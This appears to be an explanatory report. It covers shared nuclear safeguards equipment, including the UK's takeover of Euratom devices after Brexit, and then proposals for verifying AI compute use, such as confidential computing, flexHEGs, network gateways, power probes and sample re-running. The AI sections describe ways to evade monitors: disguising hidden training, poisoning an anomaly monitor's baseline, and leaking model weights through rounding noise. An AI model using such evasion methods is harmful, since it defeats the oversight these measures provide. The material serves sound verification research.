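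Shared software poses a bigger problem here than at other plants. If Euratom or the IAEA finds a programming error in the software it used to review data from an ordinary store, it can analyse the old data again and send someone to measure the fuel. At Olkiluoto, it might find the error after Posiva has buried hundreds of canisters. The plans allow for measuring fuel again if someone retrieves it, but digging up canisters to settle a doubt would be enormously expensive. Each inspectorate therefore has a strong reason to run at least one check of its own before Posiva welds a canister shut, even if the two share every instrument.

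## What happened to the shared equipment when the United Kingdom left Euratom

Equipment at a site like Olkiluoto may have to stay in use for a century, and the partners sharing it can change in that time. The United Kingdom left Euratom's safeguards system at 11 pm on 31 December 2020, while Euratom's cameras, detectors and seals were still in British plants. Its departure made it necessary to decide who owned the equipment, who could read its data and whether the IAEA could continue to trust it.

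### Three parties before 2021

The UK, Euratom and the IAEA had worked under a three-way agreement since August 1978. The UK offered the IAEA a list of civil plants that it could choose to inspect. In 2017 the IAEA was inspecting the enrichment plant at Capenhurst and parts of Sellafield that held separated plutonium, according to the UK Government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017).

Euratom inspected much more widely. Its safeguards covered over 100 British facilities and other holders of nuclear material. In 2014 it carried out about 220 inspections in Britain, which took about 1,000 person-days. Its inspectors were at Sellafield three weeks out of four, but visited some small sites only once every several years.

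At most British sites, then, only Euratom relied on its equipment. The difficult cases were at Sellafield and Capenhurst, where the IAEA might also have been using the same instruments.

The national regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), had a supporting role. It passed operators' reports to Euratom and received a copy of the letter Euratom wrote after each inspection. Euratom sent the IAEA the accounts and basic design information for the listed plants.

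The UK gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave both the EU and Euratom. The energy lawyer Silke Goldberg considered leaving Euratom a political choice because Euratom is legally separate from the EU (cited in Sudakovova 2019, *BREXATOM*). The two sides had agreed a draft text on the equipment by November 2018, so they had two years to prepare for the handover.

### What the UK took over

Under Article 84 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020), Euratom's safeguards equipment in the UK became UK property at the end of 2020. The UK had to reimburse the equipment's value and take on all of Euratom's "rights, liabilities and obligations" associated with it.

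Annex V lists what this covered. The version in the UK Government's *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2019) names five sites:

- Sellafield, the reprocessing site
- Dounreay, a former centre for fast-reactor research
- Sizewell, which has one working nuclear power station and one closed one
- Capenhurst, the enrichment plant
- Springfields, the fuel plant that had hosted the EDAS trial

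It also covers other reactors and research, medical and other facilities with safeguards equipment. The equipment falls into five categories:

| Category | What the annex lists |
|---|---|
| Seals | Single-use metal seals, fibre-optic seals and seal readers |
| Surveillance | Digital and analogue systems |
| Measurement | Gamma and neutron detectors, scanners for fuel rods and assemblies, scales and load cells |
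| Sellafield's on-site laboratory | A mass spectrometer, gamma and X-ray instruments, and gloveboxes |
| Computers | PCs, servers, screens, printers and equipment for sending data off site |

The annex does not give quantities or identify which devices the IAEA also used. The Commission was to send the UK a final inventory when the transition ended. The annex covers only Euratom's property, so devices that belonged to the IAEA were not part of the deal.

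Selling the equipment where it stood was sensible. Much of it was fixed in place, and a detector built into a plutonium line may be contaminated. If Euratom had removed everything, the UK would have had to buy and install replacements while the plants were running, and the monitoring record might have had gaps.

The liabilities could matter more than the equipment. Euratom had operated the Sellafield laboratory under a 1994 agreement with British Nuclear Fuels, then the site's operator. The annex required the UK and Euratom to release Euratom from its obligations under that agreement. Someone will eventually have to dismantle the gloveboxes, and any that have held plutonium samples will become radioactive waste. If a glovebox is worth €10,000 in the accounts but costs €200,000 to dismantle, its new owner has taken on a net liability of €190,000.

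### A price that is hard to find

The UK had to pay the value recorded in the EU's accounts for 2020. Accounts normally record equipment at its purchase price minus depreciation, which is a poor measure of its usefulness. The UK could have paid nothing for an old detector that would work for another ten years, and almost the full price for a new camera even if the IAEA then insisted on replacing it.

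The sum paid does not appear where a reader would expect it. HM Treasury's *The European Union Finances Statement 2021* (2022) lists the UK's payments for that year article by article but has no line for Article 84. The summary of British debts in the European Commission's *Consolidated annual accounts of the European Union* (2021) has no such line either.

The UK was to pay for the equipment through the regular invoices for its exit bill. The Commission did not publish the 2020 accounts until 30 June 2021, so, judging roughly from the Treasury's figures, the September 2021 invoice, which totalled €8,169 million, was probably the first that could include the price of the equipment.

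The Treasury lists about €8,197 million for outstanding EU commitments and €29 million for pensions, minus €53 million for fines. Its figures also imply a further reduction of about €51 million for other adjustments. Together these make roughly €8,120 million, which leaves about €50 million unexplained. That remainder may include payment for the equipment, but it may also include corrections to the UK's past budget contributions. It isn't a firm upper limit on what the UK paid for the equipment, because it may combine payments and refunds, and the UK may have paid for the equipment later.

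### Records, keys, software and staff

A seal is useful only with a record of how it looked when an inspector attached it. Suppose Euratom sealed a container of plutonium at Sellafield in 2019. The UK has owned that seal since 2021, but ONR would need Euratom's record of the seal's unique markings to check it. Without the record, ONR would have to attach a new seal and perhaps measure the plutonium again.

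Annex V does not mention such records. It also omits cryptographic keys, software licences and stored pictures. Other articles of the withdrawal agreement set general rules for how each side must treat information it obtained from the other, but Article 84 does not settle who receives Euratom's inspection data. ONR could at least start from the operators' reports and Euratom's letters, which had passed through it.

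It is unclear from the agreement how the parties dealt with the keys. For a shared camera of the current type, a careful handover could go as follows:

1. Euratom, the IAEA and ONR examine the housing and seals together and record the camera's public key.
2. They install a certificate for ONR and remove Euratom's, so that the camera encrypts new pictures for ONR and the IAEA only.
3. They replace the administrator's credentials, so that Euratom's staff can no longer change the settings.
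4. Euratom and the IAEA keep their old decryption keys, which they still need to read old pictures.
5. ONR attaches its own seal beside the IAEA's.

The camera can keep its signing key through the handover, as long as the key has never left the housing. The IAEA can then use the same public key to check pictures taken before and after.

Giving ONR a copy of Euratom's decryption key would be simpler but much riskier. If Euratom had used the same key for cameras in other countries, ONR could also have decrypted pictures from French or German plants. For the same reason, before handing over its computers, Euratom would have to erase any keys, passwords and data that the UK was not entitled to have.

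Unused seals need similar care. A thief could take seals from Euratom's old stock in a British store and try to use them at a plant in the EU. Euratom can easily prevent this by cancelling the seals' numbers.

The UK took over Euratom's rights associated with the equipment, which might include licences for the software that runs it. But a treaty between the UK and the EU does not bind outside suppliers, whose licences may forbid transfers. The UK would probably also need the IAEA's consent for iRAP, the review program that Euratom and the IAEA develop together. Without a licence, ONR could own a working detector but be unable to analyse its readings or get software updates.

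Trained staff were the hardest thing to transfer, because the annex didn't cover people and Euratom's inspectors worked for the Commission. In 2017, the government had asked ONR to set up a national safeguards system (ONR, *UK SSAC and safeguards post-Brexit*). By the end of ONR's first year in charge, its safeguards team had grown from six people to 26 (ONR, 2022).

ONR also needed a new computer system to track nuclear material. Sudakovova writes that the system was supposed to be running alongside Euratom's by the end of 2018, ready to take over in March 2019. The transition period gave ONR another 21 months. The *Office for Nuclear Regulation Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021) records that ONR met all its reporting obligations under the new rules and sent the IAEA its first full submission early in 2021. This is ONR's own assessment, and it concerns reports more than instruments.

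### When the inspected state owns the instruments

Article 84 made the UK the owner of instruments that monitored British plants. This is hard to reconcile with the UK Government's 2017 factsheet, which called it a fundamental principle that verification is independent of the country and performed by international inspectorates. The overlap between the equipment's owner and the operator being monitored is especially close at Sellafield, because the state also owns the company that runs the site.

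Legal ownership alone does not disqualify a device, because the IAEA's general policy lets a state or an operator own joint-use equipment. The more important question is who could open the device or change its software while the IAEA was absent. The answer differs from one kind of equipment to another:

| Equipment | Why the new owner matters | What the IAEA could do |
|---|---|---|
| Camera with a protected signing key | The UK could try to alter it, but opening the core destroys the keys | Check the housing and seals, then keep using it |
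| Detector with unsigned readings | Someone could change the readings on the cable | Protect the cable or add signatures, and test the detector with a known source |
| Scale | Someone could change its calibration | Test it with known weights and seal the settings |
| Server or network router | Someone could delay or delete data | Check signatures and file numbers, and keep its own copy of the data |
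| Review computer | Someone could install software that hides events | Use its own computer |

The IAEA could therefore have kept a well-protected camera, but it would have had to replace or add protection to any detector that had depended on Euratom's supervision. The IAEA's assumption that the state was hostile may have looked excessive while Euratom was its partner, but it would have made the change of owner much easier to accept.

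The published agreements give the IAEA the right to recheck or replace any device at Sellafield or Capenhurst, but they do not record whether it did so. The IAEA and the UK signed a two-party agreement in June 2018, which took effect on the day the transition ended. The UK's foreign ministry (FCDO) published the text as *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2024).

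Articles 72 and 73 repeat the IAEA's rights under INFCIRC/193 to make its own measurements, check instruments and, where the Subsidiary Arrangements allow, install equipment and seals. The two sides had to make every effort to bring those arrangements into force within 90 days.

The agreement also required the UK to report all the nuclear material held at the listed plants on 31 December 2020, which gave the IAEA a new baseline. The IAEA could send inspectors to verify the report, and if it doubted the old camera record for a store, it could measure the contents again.

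This would be slow but feasible. Suppose a store holds 5,000 cans of plutonium and inspectors can measure 20 a day. Measuring every can would take 250 working days, while measuring a random sample of 300 would take 15. If someone had tampered with 1 per cent of the cans, the sample would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one tampered can.

### How ONR differs from Euratom as a partner

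On paper, ONR's position resembles Euratom's. The withdrawal agreement requires the UK to run a safeguards system with the same effectiveness and coverage as Euratom's. The new IAEA agreement requires the IAEA to make full use of the British system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

However, the IAEA has less reason to rely on ONR's word, because ONR belongs to the state under inspection. Its board makes it independent of the plant operators and of day-to-day politics, but the government pays for the new safeguards system. The Nuclear Institute's *Funding arrangements for the UK's new nuclear safeguards regime until March 2022* (2020) reproduces a letter in which the government promised to fund the system for its first 15 months.

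Under the 1992 rule of "one job, one person", an ONR inspector could change a sealed camera unit alone, just as a Euratom inspector could. But a British official would then be vouching for a British plant, which raises the old worry about delegation. The IAEA would need more frequent quality checks, so sharing the work would save it less labour.

The IAEA may also have to pay for more equipment. Under the new agreement, each side pays its own expenses, and the IAEA pays for any extra measurements its inspectors request. It can no longer count on the Commission to finance an instrument they both need at a British plant.

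The larger change was at the plants that the IAEA had not selected for inspection. Euratom had inspected them as an outside body, but now only ONR routinely inspects them. The IAEA still receives their accounts, now from ONR rather than through Euratom, and may select the plants later. No camera-sharing arrangement could make up for losing an independent inspectorate at those sites.

The UK had unusually little reason to cheat, so this was a mild test of trust. It already has nuclear weapons, and the agreement lets it withdraw material or remove a plant from the list for national security reasons if it notifies the IAEA in advance. According to the factsheet, such withdrawals had come to involve only small quantities, for uses such as calibrating instruments. Because the UK can withdraw material openly, it would gain little from faking pictures of it. If a state without nuclear weapons left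 Euratom, the IAEA would have a much stronger case for replacing any device it could not fully check.

Relations with the IAEA have stayed good. According to its 2024/25 annual report, ONR helped make possible an IAEA safeguards training centre at Capenhurst, one of the two sites where the IAEA was inspecting before the UK left Euratom.

### What a less friendly exit would need

Euratom kept legal rights over some of the material it no longer monitored. Under Article 83, when a member state or an EU company has the right to use plutonium or enriched uranium left in the UK, Euratom may require that it be moved to a store the Commission can supervise. Until the material is moved, Euratom depends on British records and instruments for information about it. A departing partner may therefore need some data for years after it gives up the equipment.

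The UK and the EU could negotiate this because both wanted an orderly exit. If they had failed to agree, Euratom would have owned equipment in plants that its inspectors might no longer have been allowed to enter, and the UK would have had the devices but perhaps not the passwords to run them. Each side could have used this to pressure the other, while the IAEA depended on both.

A joint-use arrangement could reduce this risk by setting the exit terms at the start:

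- **Ownership and cost:** who may buy each device, how the partners will calculate the price, and who will pay to dismantle it.
- **Access:** which certificates and passwords expire, and who attends when technicians replace them.
- **Data:** who keeps a copy of the old records, for how long, and who may read them.
- **Continuity:** how long the equipment keeps running under the old rules while the remaining partners check or replace it.

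Either party to the new UK–IAEA agreement can end it with six months' notice if, after consultation, it considers that the agreement can no longer serve its purpose. That is probably enough time to change the certificates on a few dozen cameras, but it would be very short for designing, testing and installing a new plutonium detector in a working plant.

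## Proposals for monitoring AI chips with equipment several states trust

AI companies train their largest models on specialised chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres. *Training* adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. *Inference* is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. AI compute monitoring means checking how operators use large collections of these chips, to verify that they comply with a rule or agreement.

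Nuclear inspectors can often measure material again. Computation is harder to recheck, because a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as after a permitted one. AI inspectors would therefore depend heavily on evidence collected while the chips were running.

### What an agreement might need to verify

Suppose two states limit the size of training runs, measured in arithmetic operations. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and a company uses 40 per cent of that capacity for 90 days, the run takes about 3 × 10^25 operations. To check this figure, an inspector has to know how many chips there are, how long they ran and what they were doing. If the same chips could have reached 50 per cent, the company could have used the spare capacity for a secret run a quarter as large.

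Counting the chips assigned to each job would not be enough, because a government could split one large job into many small ones that look harmless. For this reason, a 2025 edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the method's feasibility between states as low.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem of monitoring AI chips into three tasks: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They compare eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Inspectors and registries are more common in these proposals than new devices.

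| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Inspections on demand at suspicious sites | 6 |
| Tamper-proof cameras | 5 |
| Functions on the chip | 4 |
| Devices outside the chip | 4 |
| Re-running declared work | 3 |

Some of these ideas go back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite for tracking chips and re-running declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveyed verification methods for three example policy goals.

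Two longer studies followed in July 2025. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical (security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence). Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully built. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concentrate on proving facts about a computation without revealing the data.

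### Finding the chips and watching the building

New AI chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that three firms make the fast memory AI chips need. Inspectors could count chips at these factories and follow them to registered data centres.

Existing chips are harder to monitor. The research group Epoch AI estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but located the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so governments could find more.

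Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. Instruments inside declared data centres cannot detect chips hidden elsewhere.

Inside a declared data centre, cameras and seals could serve much the same purpose as they do in a nuclear store. A camera could record someone removing a server or connecting an unapproved cable, and a seal could reveal that someone had opened a rack. Neither can distinguish training from inference. They would mainly protect other instruments, such as a network tap, which is useless if the operator can bypass it with a second cable.

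### Functions on the chip

Harack and colleagues describe two technical schemes for verifying what happens inside a data centre. One uses *confidential computing*, a feature that some leading AI chips already have. The chip runs code in a protected area that the operator cannot read, and signs a statement identifying the code. A foreign verifier could check the statement without seeing the model or its training data.

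To rely on a protected area within a chip, the verifier would have to trust the company that designed the chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes such areas as fast but dependent on the hardware vendor and on a sound implementation. A Chinese inspectorate would have to rely on Nvidia's chips, and an American one on Huawei's. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

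A more ambitious idea is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set it out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025), a study for ARIA, a British government research agency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains the basic design, in which a tamper-proof box holds the AI chip and a small supervising processor that checks every instruction and data transfer. The processor could count operations, enforce a limit and prove that the chip had kept to it.

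Manufacturers could build the supervisor into new chips, or retrofit it to existing ones to avoid waiting for a new generation. Petrie and Aarne (2025) cover both options in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* and also consider using the network card instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still classed flexHEGs as conceptual in June 2025.

A device that can block forbidden work can also block permitted work, so whoever controls its software could halt another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. States would probably want the same rule for software updates, because an update could change what the device blocks.

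### A network gateway without a commonly trusted processor

The second scheme of Harack and colleagues records the data that pass through the network, without changing the AI chips. It relies on *hashes*, which are short strings computed from data. Nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash, so an operator who hands over a hash commits to the original data without revealing them.

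Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published a detailed design for such a device in June 2026. Their gateway sits where a data centre connects to the outside world. Outgoing data would pass through it as follows:

1. A processor overwrites parts of each data packet in which the operator could hide a message, such as arbitrary connection numbers.
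2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot signal through their timing.
3. The verifier's processor computes hashes of the contents.
4. The hashes pass through a timing stage that the operator controls, which keeps the verifier's processor from smuggling out anything else.
5. The hashes travel to the verifier along a dedicated optical fibre. A passive splitter gives the operator a copy of everything on it.
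6. The operator stores the original data. The verifier can later choose some hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

In the first step, the replacement numbers must be random, and neither side may choose them. Each side's device commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them bit by bit. If one side contributes 0110 and the other 1010, the result is 1100, with a 1 wherever the two differ. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose randomly.

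The splitters remove the need for a processor that both sides trust. They divide the light in a fibre and, with components that let light pass only one way, allow one side to watch the other's equipment without interfering. The EDAS box at Springfields similarly copied an operator's signal, but protected the inspector's copy with a key inside the box. Cankaya and colleagues instead rely on each side being able to check the other's processors directly.

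The gateway leaves one large gap. When the verifier repeats an AI computation, tiny rounding differences can change the output, so the check has to allow small deviations, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per *token*, the unit of text a model produces, often part of a word. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about 2.3 days.

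That is a worst case, in which the operator controls every output and runs every chip at full capacity. The best remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software intended to do this for a leading model. By comparison, faked hardware failures could carry only about a thousand bits a day.

Even a perfect gateway would only make it difficult to get the results of secret training out of the building, not prevent the training. To detect the training, the verifier would need either taps on the network between the chips, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to later work, or a different kind of sensor.

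Cankaya and colleagues had not built the gateway when they published the design. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a single typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built packet-cleaning equipment that works at that speed, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. No one has tested whether the whole system withstands a determined attacker.

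### Reading the power cable

A GPU, the most common type of AI chip, draws current in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it answers questions. During training, the current dips briefly at regular intervals as the GPU updates the model's parameters. A verifier can record the pattern with a coil clamped around the power cable, without cutting the cable or installing anything on the chip.

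Researchers published three tests of this general idea in 2026.

| Test | What it measured | Main result | Hardest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | The chips' own readings, on nine GPU types | 98% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | Current from an external probe, on one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson, November | Current from an external probe, on one H200 | All 188 hidden training episodes detected | The evasion that did best in the other two tests is missing |

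*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses data that the chips already report, so collecting it adds no overhead. But software under the operator's control reads the data, so a dishonest operator could replay old readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoids this risk by using a probe that belongs to the verifier. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, and trained a program to tell them apart.

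They then tested four ways of hiding training from the program. The most successful alternated ordinary inference with short updates to a small set of added parameters. All four slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so even a cheat who escaped detection would train substantially more slowly.

The probe could itself reveal confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have used similar physical measurements to recover the structure and parameters of models, so an operator might refuse to let a rival state keep detailed recordings. A probe that measures less often might be an acceptable compromise, because their program did almost as well when they kept only one in 256 measurements. They did not test how much such a recording would still reveal.

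Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tests a monitor that checks whether a chip is doing its declared work. The operator declares what the chip will do, and the verifier records the supply current for that work in advance. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the current stops resembling the recordings, so it needs no examples of cheating. On the test day it detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

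The method is only as reliable as the advance recordings. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5 per cent of the sample recordings would exceed it. When he added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 honest ones, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed one kind of disguised training completely. Ninety seconds of cheating during a half-hour recording session could therefore stop the monitor from detecting that kind of training, and no alarm would reveal the failure.

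An inspector would have to watch the recording session, just as someone has to watch a seal being attached. Kimpson also recommends testing the monitor from time to time with known training. This training has to be hard to detect, because the blinded monitor still detected more than 99 per cent of undisguised training.

False alarms could also become unmanageable at scale. If 10,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour. Kimpson used a small model on a single GPU, and nobody yet knows how the rate would change on a large cluster that runs many models.

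### Trusted computers that repeat a sample

Repeating some of the work is a more direct way to check an operator's declaration. *Trusting What You Cannot See*, published in March 2026, describes a system for companies that pay a provider to train a model. In this system, the provider stores hashes and intermediate results during training, and a protected computer later recalculates small blocks of the work and compares the answers. The recalculated answer does not match if a block is false, and an altered record no longer matches its hash.

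Checking a random sample of records costs less than checking them all. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in 1,000, however many records there are. Like the quality checks that the IAEA and Euratom make on each other's work, these checks would probably miss an isolated false record.

Rival states also need somewhere to check the records, because the records contain models and data that neither would show the other. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, secure and maintain together. The operator submits the original data, computers there check whether the data match the earlier hashes and comply with the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

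*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* considers mathematical proofs of correct computation as an alternative. Anyone can check such a proof without trusting the hardware that produced it, but producing one takes a lot of computation. Re-running samples takes much less, but gives statistical confidence instead of certainty.

Repeating declared work cannot reveal work the operator did not declare. Baker and colleagues therefore combine this check with power meters. If the meters indicate that a cluster performed 100 units of computation and the verified declarations add up to 80, the operator has to explain the other 20. The estimate has to allow for inefficiency, which an operator could exaggerate to hide work.

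### Who would control the equipment

These designs give the verifier very different amounts of control. The entries on opening and updating are partly inferences from who supplies each part and who relies on it.

| Device | Who would build it | Who could open or update it | What a foreign verifier would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | The chip maker | The chip maker, for the protected software | A signed statement and hashes |
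| FlexHEG | A chip maker or a supplier of retrofits | Probably several states, acting together | Proof that the chip followed the rules |
| Network gateway | Each side, for the parts it relies on | Each side, for its own parts | Hashes |
| Power probe | The verifier | The verifier | The full recording of the current |
| Neutral data centre | Both sides together | Both sides together | The result of each check |

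The power probe is the simplest to arrange because the verifier owns it outright. Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to need access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site, which states may find harder to accept than the device itself. Confidential computing needs little new equipment in the data centre, but it leaves most of the control with a company in one of the states concerned.

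### What is ready and what needs years

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought engineers might design, build and deploy devices outside the chip in as little as several months. Adding new functions to the chip itself would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the world's stock of chips.

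Baker and colleagues are similarly cautious, and expect that cheats could get around both the on-chip and the external devices until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that controls its staff.

The estimate of several months seems plausible for a prototype. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Deployment would probably take longer, as the IAEA's slow replacement of more than 1,200 surveillance cameras suggests. Installing a gateway at each data centre would be a task of comparable size, but providing a probe or a sealed box for each of 20 million chips would be a far larger one.

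Work on pilots has begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo says it is building a system that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo is a hardware company that also hosted the GPU for both power-probe studies, so it has a commercial interest in the field. It reports that another company, Lucid Computing, operates racks of H100 servers and that a government-funded team attacks them. The attackers control the test plan and publish failures as well as successes, so their findings should be more informative than a demonstration by a device's own designers.

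### What the proposals take from nuclear safeguards

Many of these proposals cite nuclear history, mostly treaties between rivals. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a case where better verification made an agreement possible. Cankaya and colleagues name the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the START arms-reduction treaties as possible models. Baker and colleagues borrow a rule from non-proliferation under which inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate.

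Kimpson treats an alarm like an *anomaly* in the IAEA's safeguards glossary. It starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. He also compares his advance recordings with the templates that inspectors might use to recognise nuclear warheads. In both cases, the main difficulty is showing that the original is genuine.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) makes the most systematic comparison, matching 24 IAEA tools with possible AI equivalents. It rates a public database of open sources as highly feasible and voluntary company reports as moderately feasible. It rates hardware inventories, modelled on the lists that nuclear plants submit, as less feasible because they would need a central body with the power to demand them.

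None of these proposals appears to draw on Euratom or joint-use equipment. That is surprising, since several include similar solutions, such as signed data, tamper-proof housings and copies that cannot disturb the original signal. Part of the reason may be that Euratom and the IAEA are partners, while the AI proposals are designed for opponents. But the IAEA also designs its shared equipment to withstand a hostile state, so its rules on access, repairs and updates are relevant to an AI data centre.

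### No international inspectorate yet

No international inspectorate for AI compute exists, and the nearest developments are talks and research. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). The agreement to take these two steps does not give anyone access to a data centre.

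*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. It describes the methods as varying in maturity and needing more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. The United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board has also published a brief on AI verification. According to a summary in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the brief defines verification as the ability to attest independently to how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly.

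In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Reuters reported these terms in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, published by The Jerusalem Post.

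These auditors will differ from an inspectorate in almost every way that matters here. Each company hires its own, whereas an operator in the EU cannot choose its Euratom inspectors. They will audit the safety of models, which need not involve counting chips or looking for undeclared training. The pledges are also voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

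All six companies are also American. The published commitments do not entitle other governments to access the data centres, install instruments or receive the auditors' findings. China could not use such an audit to reach its own conclusion about American AI, and the accord places no obligations on Chinese companies.

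## A shared monitoring arrangement for an AI data centre, worked through

This example and all its numbers are invented for illustration. A company runs a data centre with 12,800 AI chips, in 200 racks of 64. Its government, the host state, has agreed with a rival state that nobody may train a model with more than 10^25 operations without declaring it.

Two inspectorates check the site. The host state relies on the *home inspectorate*, and the rival relies on the *outside inspectorate*. The inspectorates share 200 monitoring devices, one on the network cables of each rack.

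The devices cannot record everything. Baker and colleagues put connections between servers or racks at roughly 100 gigabytes a second, which would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. Each device therefore copies one block of data in 10,000, chosen at random. It sends the copy to the operator for storage and a signed hash of it to both inspectorates. The operator has to store about 173 terabytes a day from all the devices combined.

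This sample is large enough to expose big jobs. If a block is one megabyte, a hidden job that sends only 10 gigabytes past a device has a 63 per cent chance of leaving at least one block in the sample (1 − 0.9999^10,000). Training across many racks sends far more data than that.

The devices miss data that stay inside a rack, but a single rack would need more than 12 years to reach the limit, assuming each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the operator uses 40 per cent of that capacity. To reach it in 90 days, a cheat would need 51 racks working together, and the traffic between them would have to pass the devices.

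### Choosing a supplier

The IAEA can use a camera that governments helped to develop, because it assesses each device itself. The two inspectorates can adopt this practice, but they probably cannot find a supplier they both trust.

They could develop the device together. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes this for inspections of nuclear warheads. Both sides agree on the design, and neither may include a part that the other does not fully understand. The host checks several finished copies for leaks. The inspecting side then picks one at random for the inspection and takes at least one other home to examine.

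States have some experience designing monitoring equipment together. In June 2009, the United Kingdom and Norway tested two jointly designed prototype *information barriers* at a mock dismantlement site, according to the UK government (2010). An information barrier measures a secret object and releases only an agreed result. The two countries are allies, so the exercise is better evidence that the procedure is practical than that it would work between hostile states.

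In *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (2007), Keith Tolk, who also co-wrote the IAEA's joint-use conditions, recommends buying parts anonymously where possible so that an adversary does not know which ones to alter. He also recommends buying enough critical chips at the start to last the whole inspection regime. Anonymous buying works for ordinary processors, which have thousands of customers, but the maker of a specialised monitor would know exactly who wanted 200 of them. The partners should therefore build the monitor from common parts.

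Even then, someone could alter a chip at the factory. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique protects sufficiently against this. The inspectorates also need to examine some of the finished devices.

### Taking 45 devices to a laboratory

Suppose someone has altered 10 of the 200 devices, and the outside inspectorate takes 45 at random to its own laboratory. It leaves 155 behind. The chance that the first altered device is among those left behind is 155 in 200. If it is, the chance for the next is 154 in 199, and so on for all ten:

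(155/200) × (154/199) × (153/198) × … × (146/191) ≈ 0.073

The inspectorate therefore has about a 93 per cent chance of drawing at least one altered device (1 − 0.073 = 0.927). Its chance of discovering the tampering is as high only if the laboratory recognises every altered device it examines, and falls to about 70 per cent if the laboratory recognises an altered device only half the time.

A sample of 45 has only a 22.5 per cent chance of including a single altered device, but one device hides only one rack. Breaking the limit in 90 days would require altering 51 devices, and the chance that the sample would miss all of them is less than one in a million.

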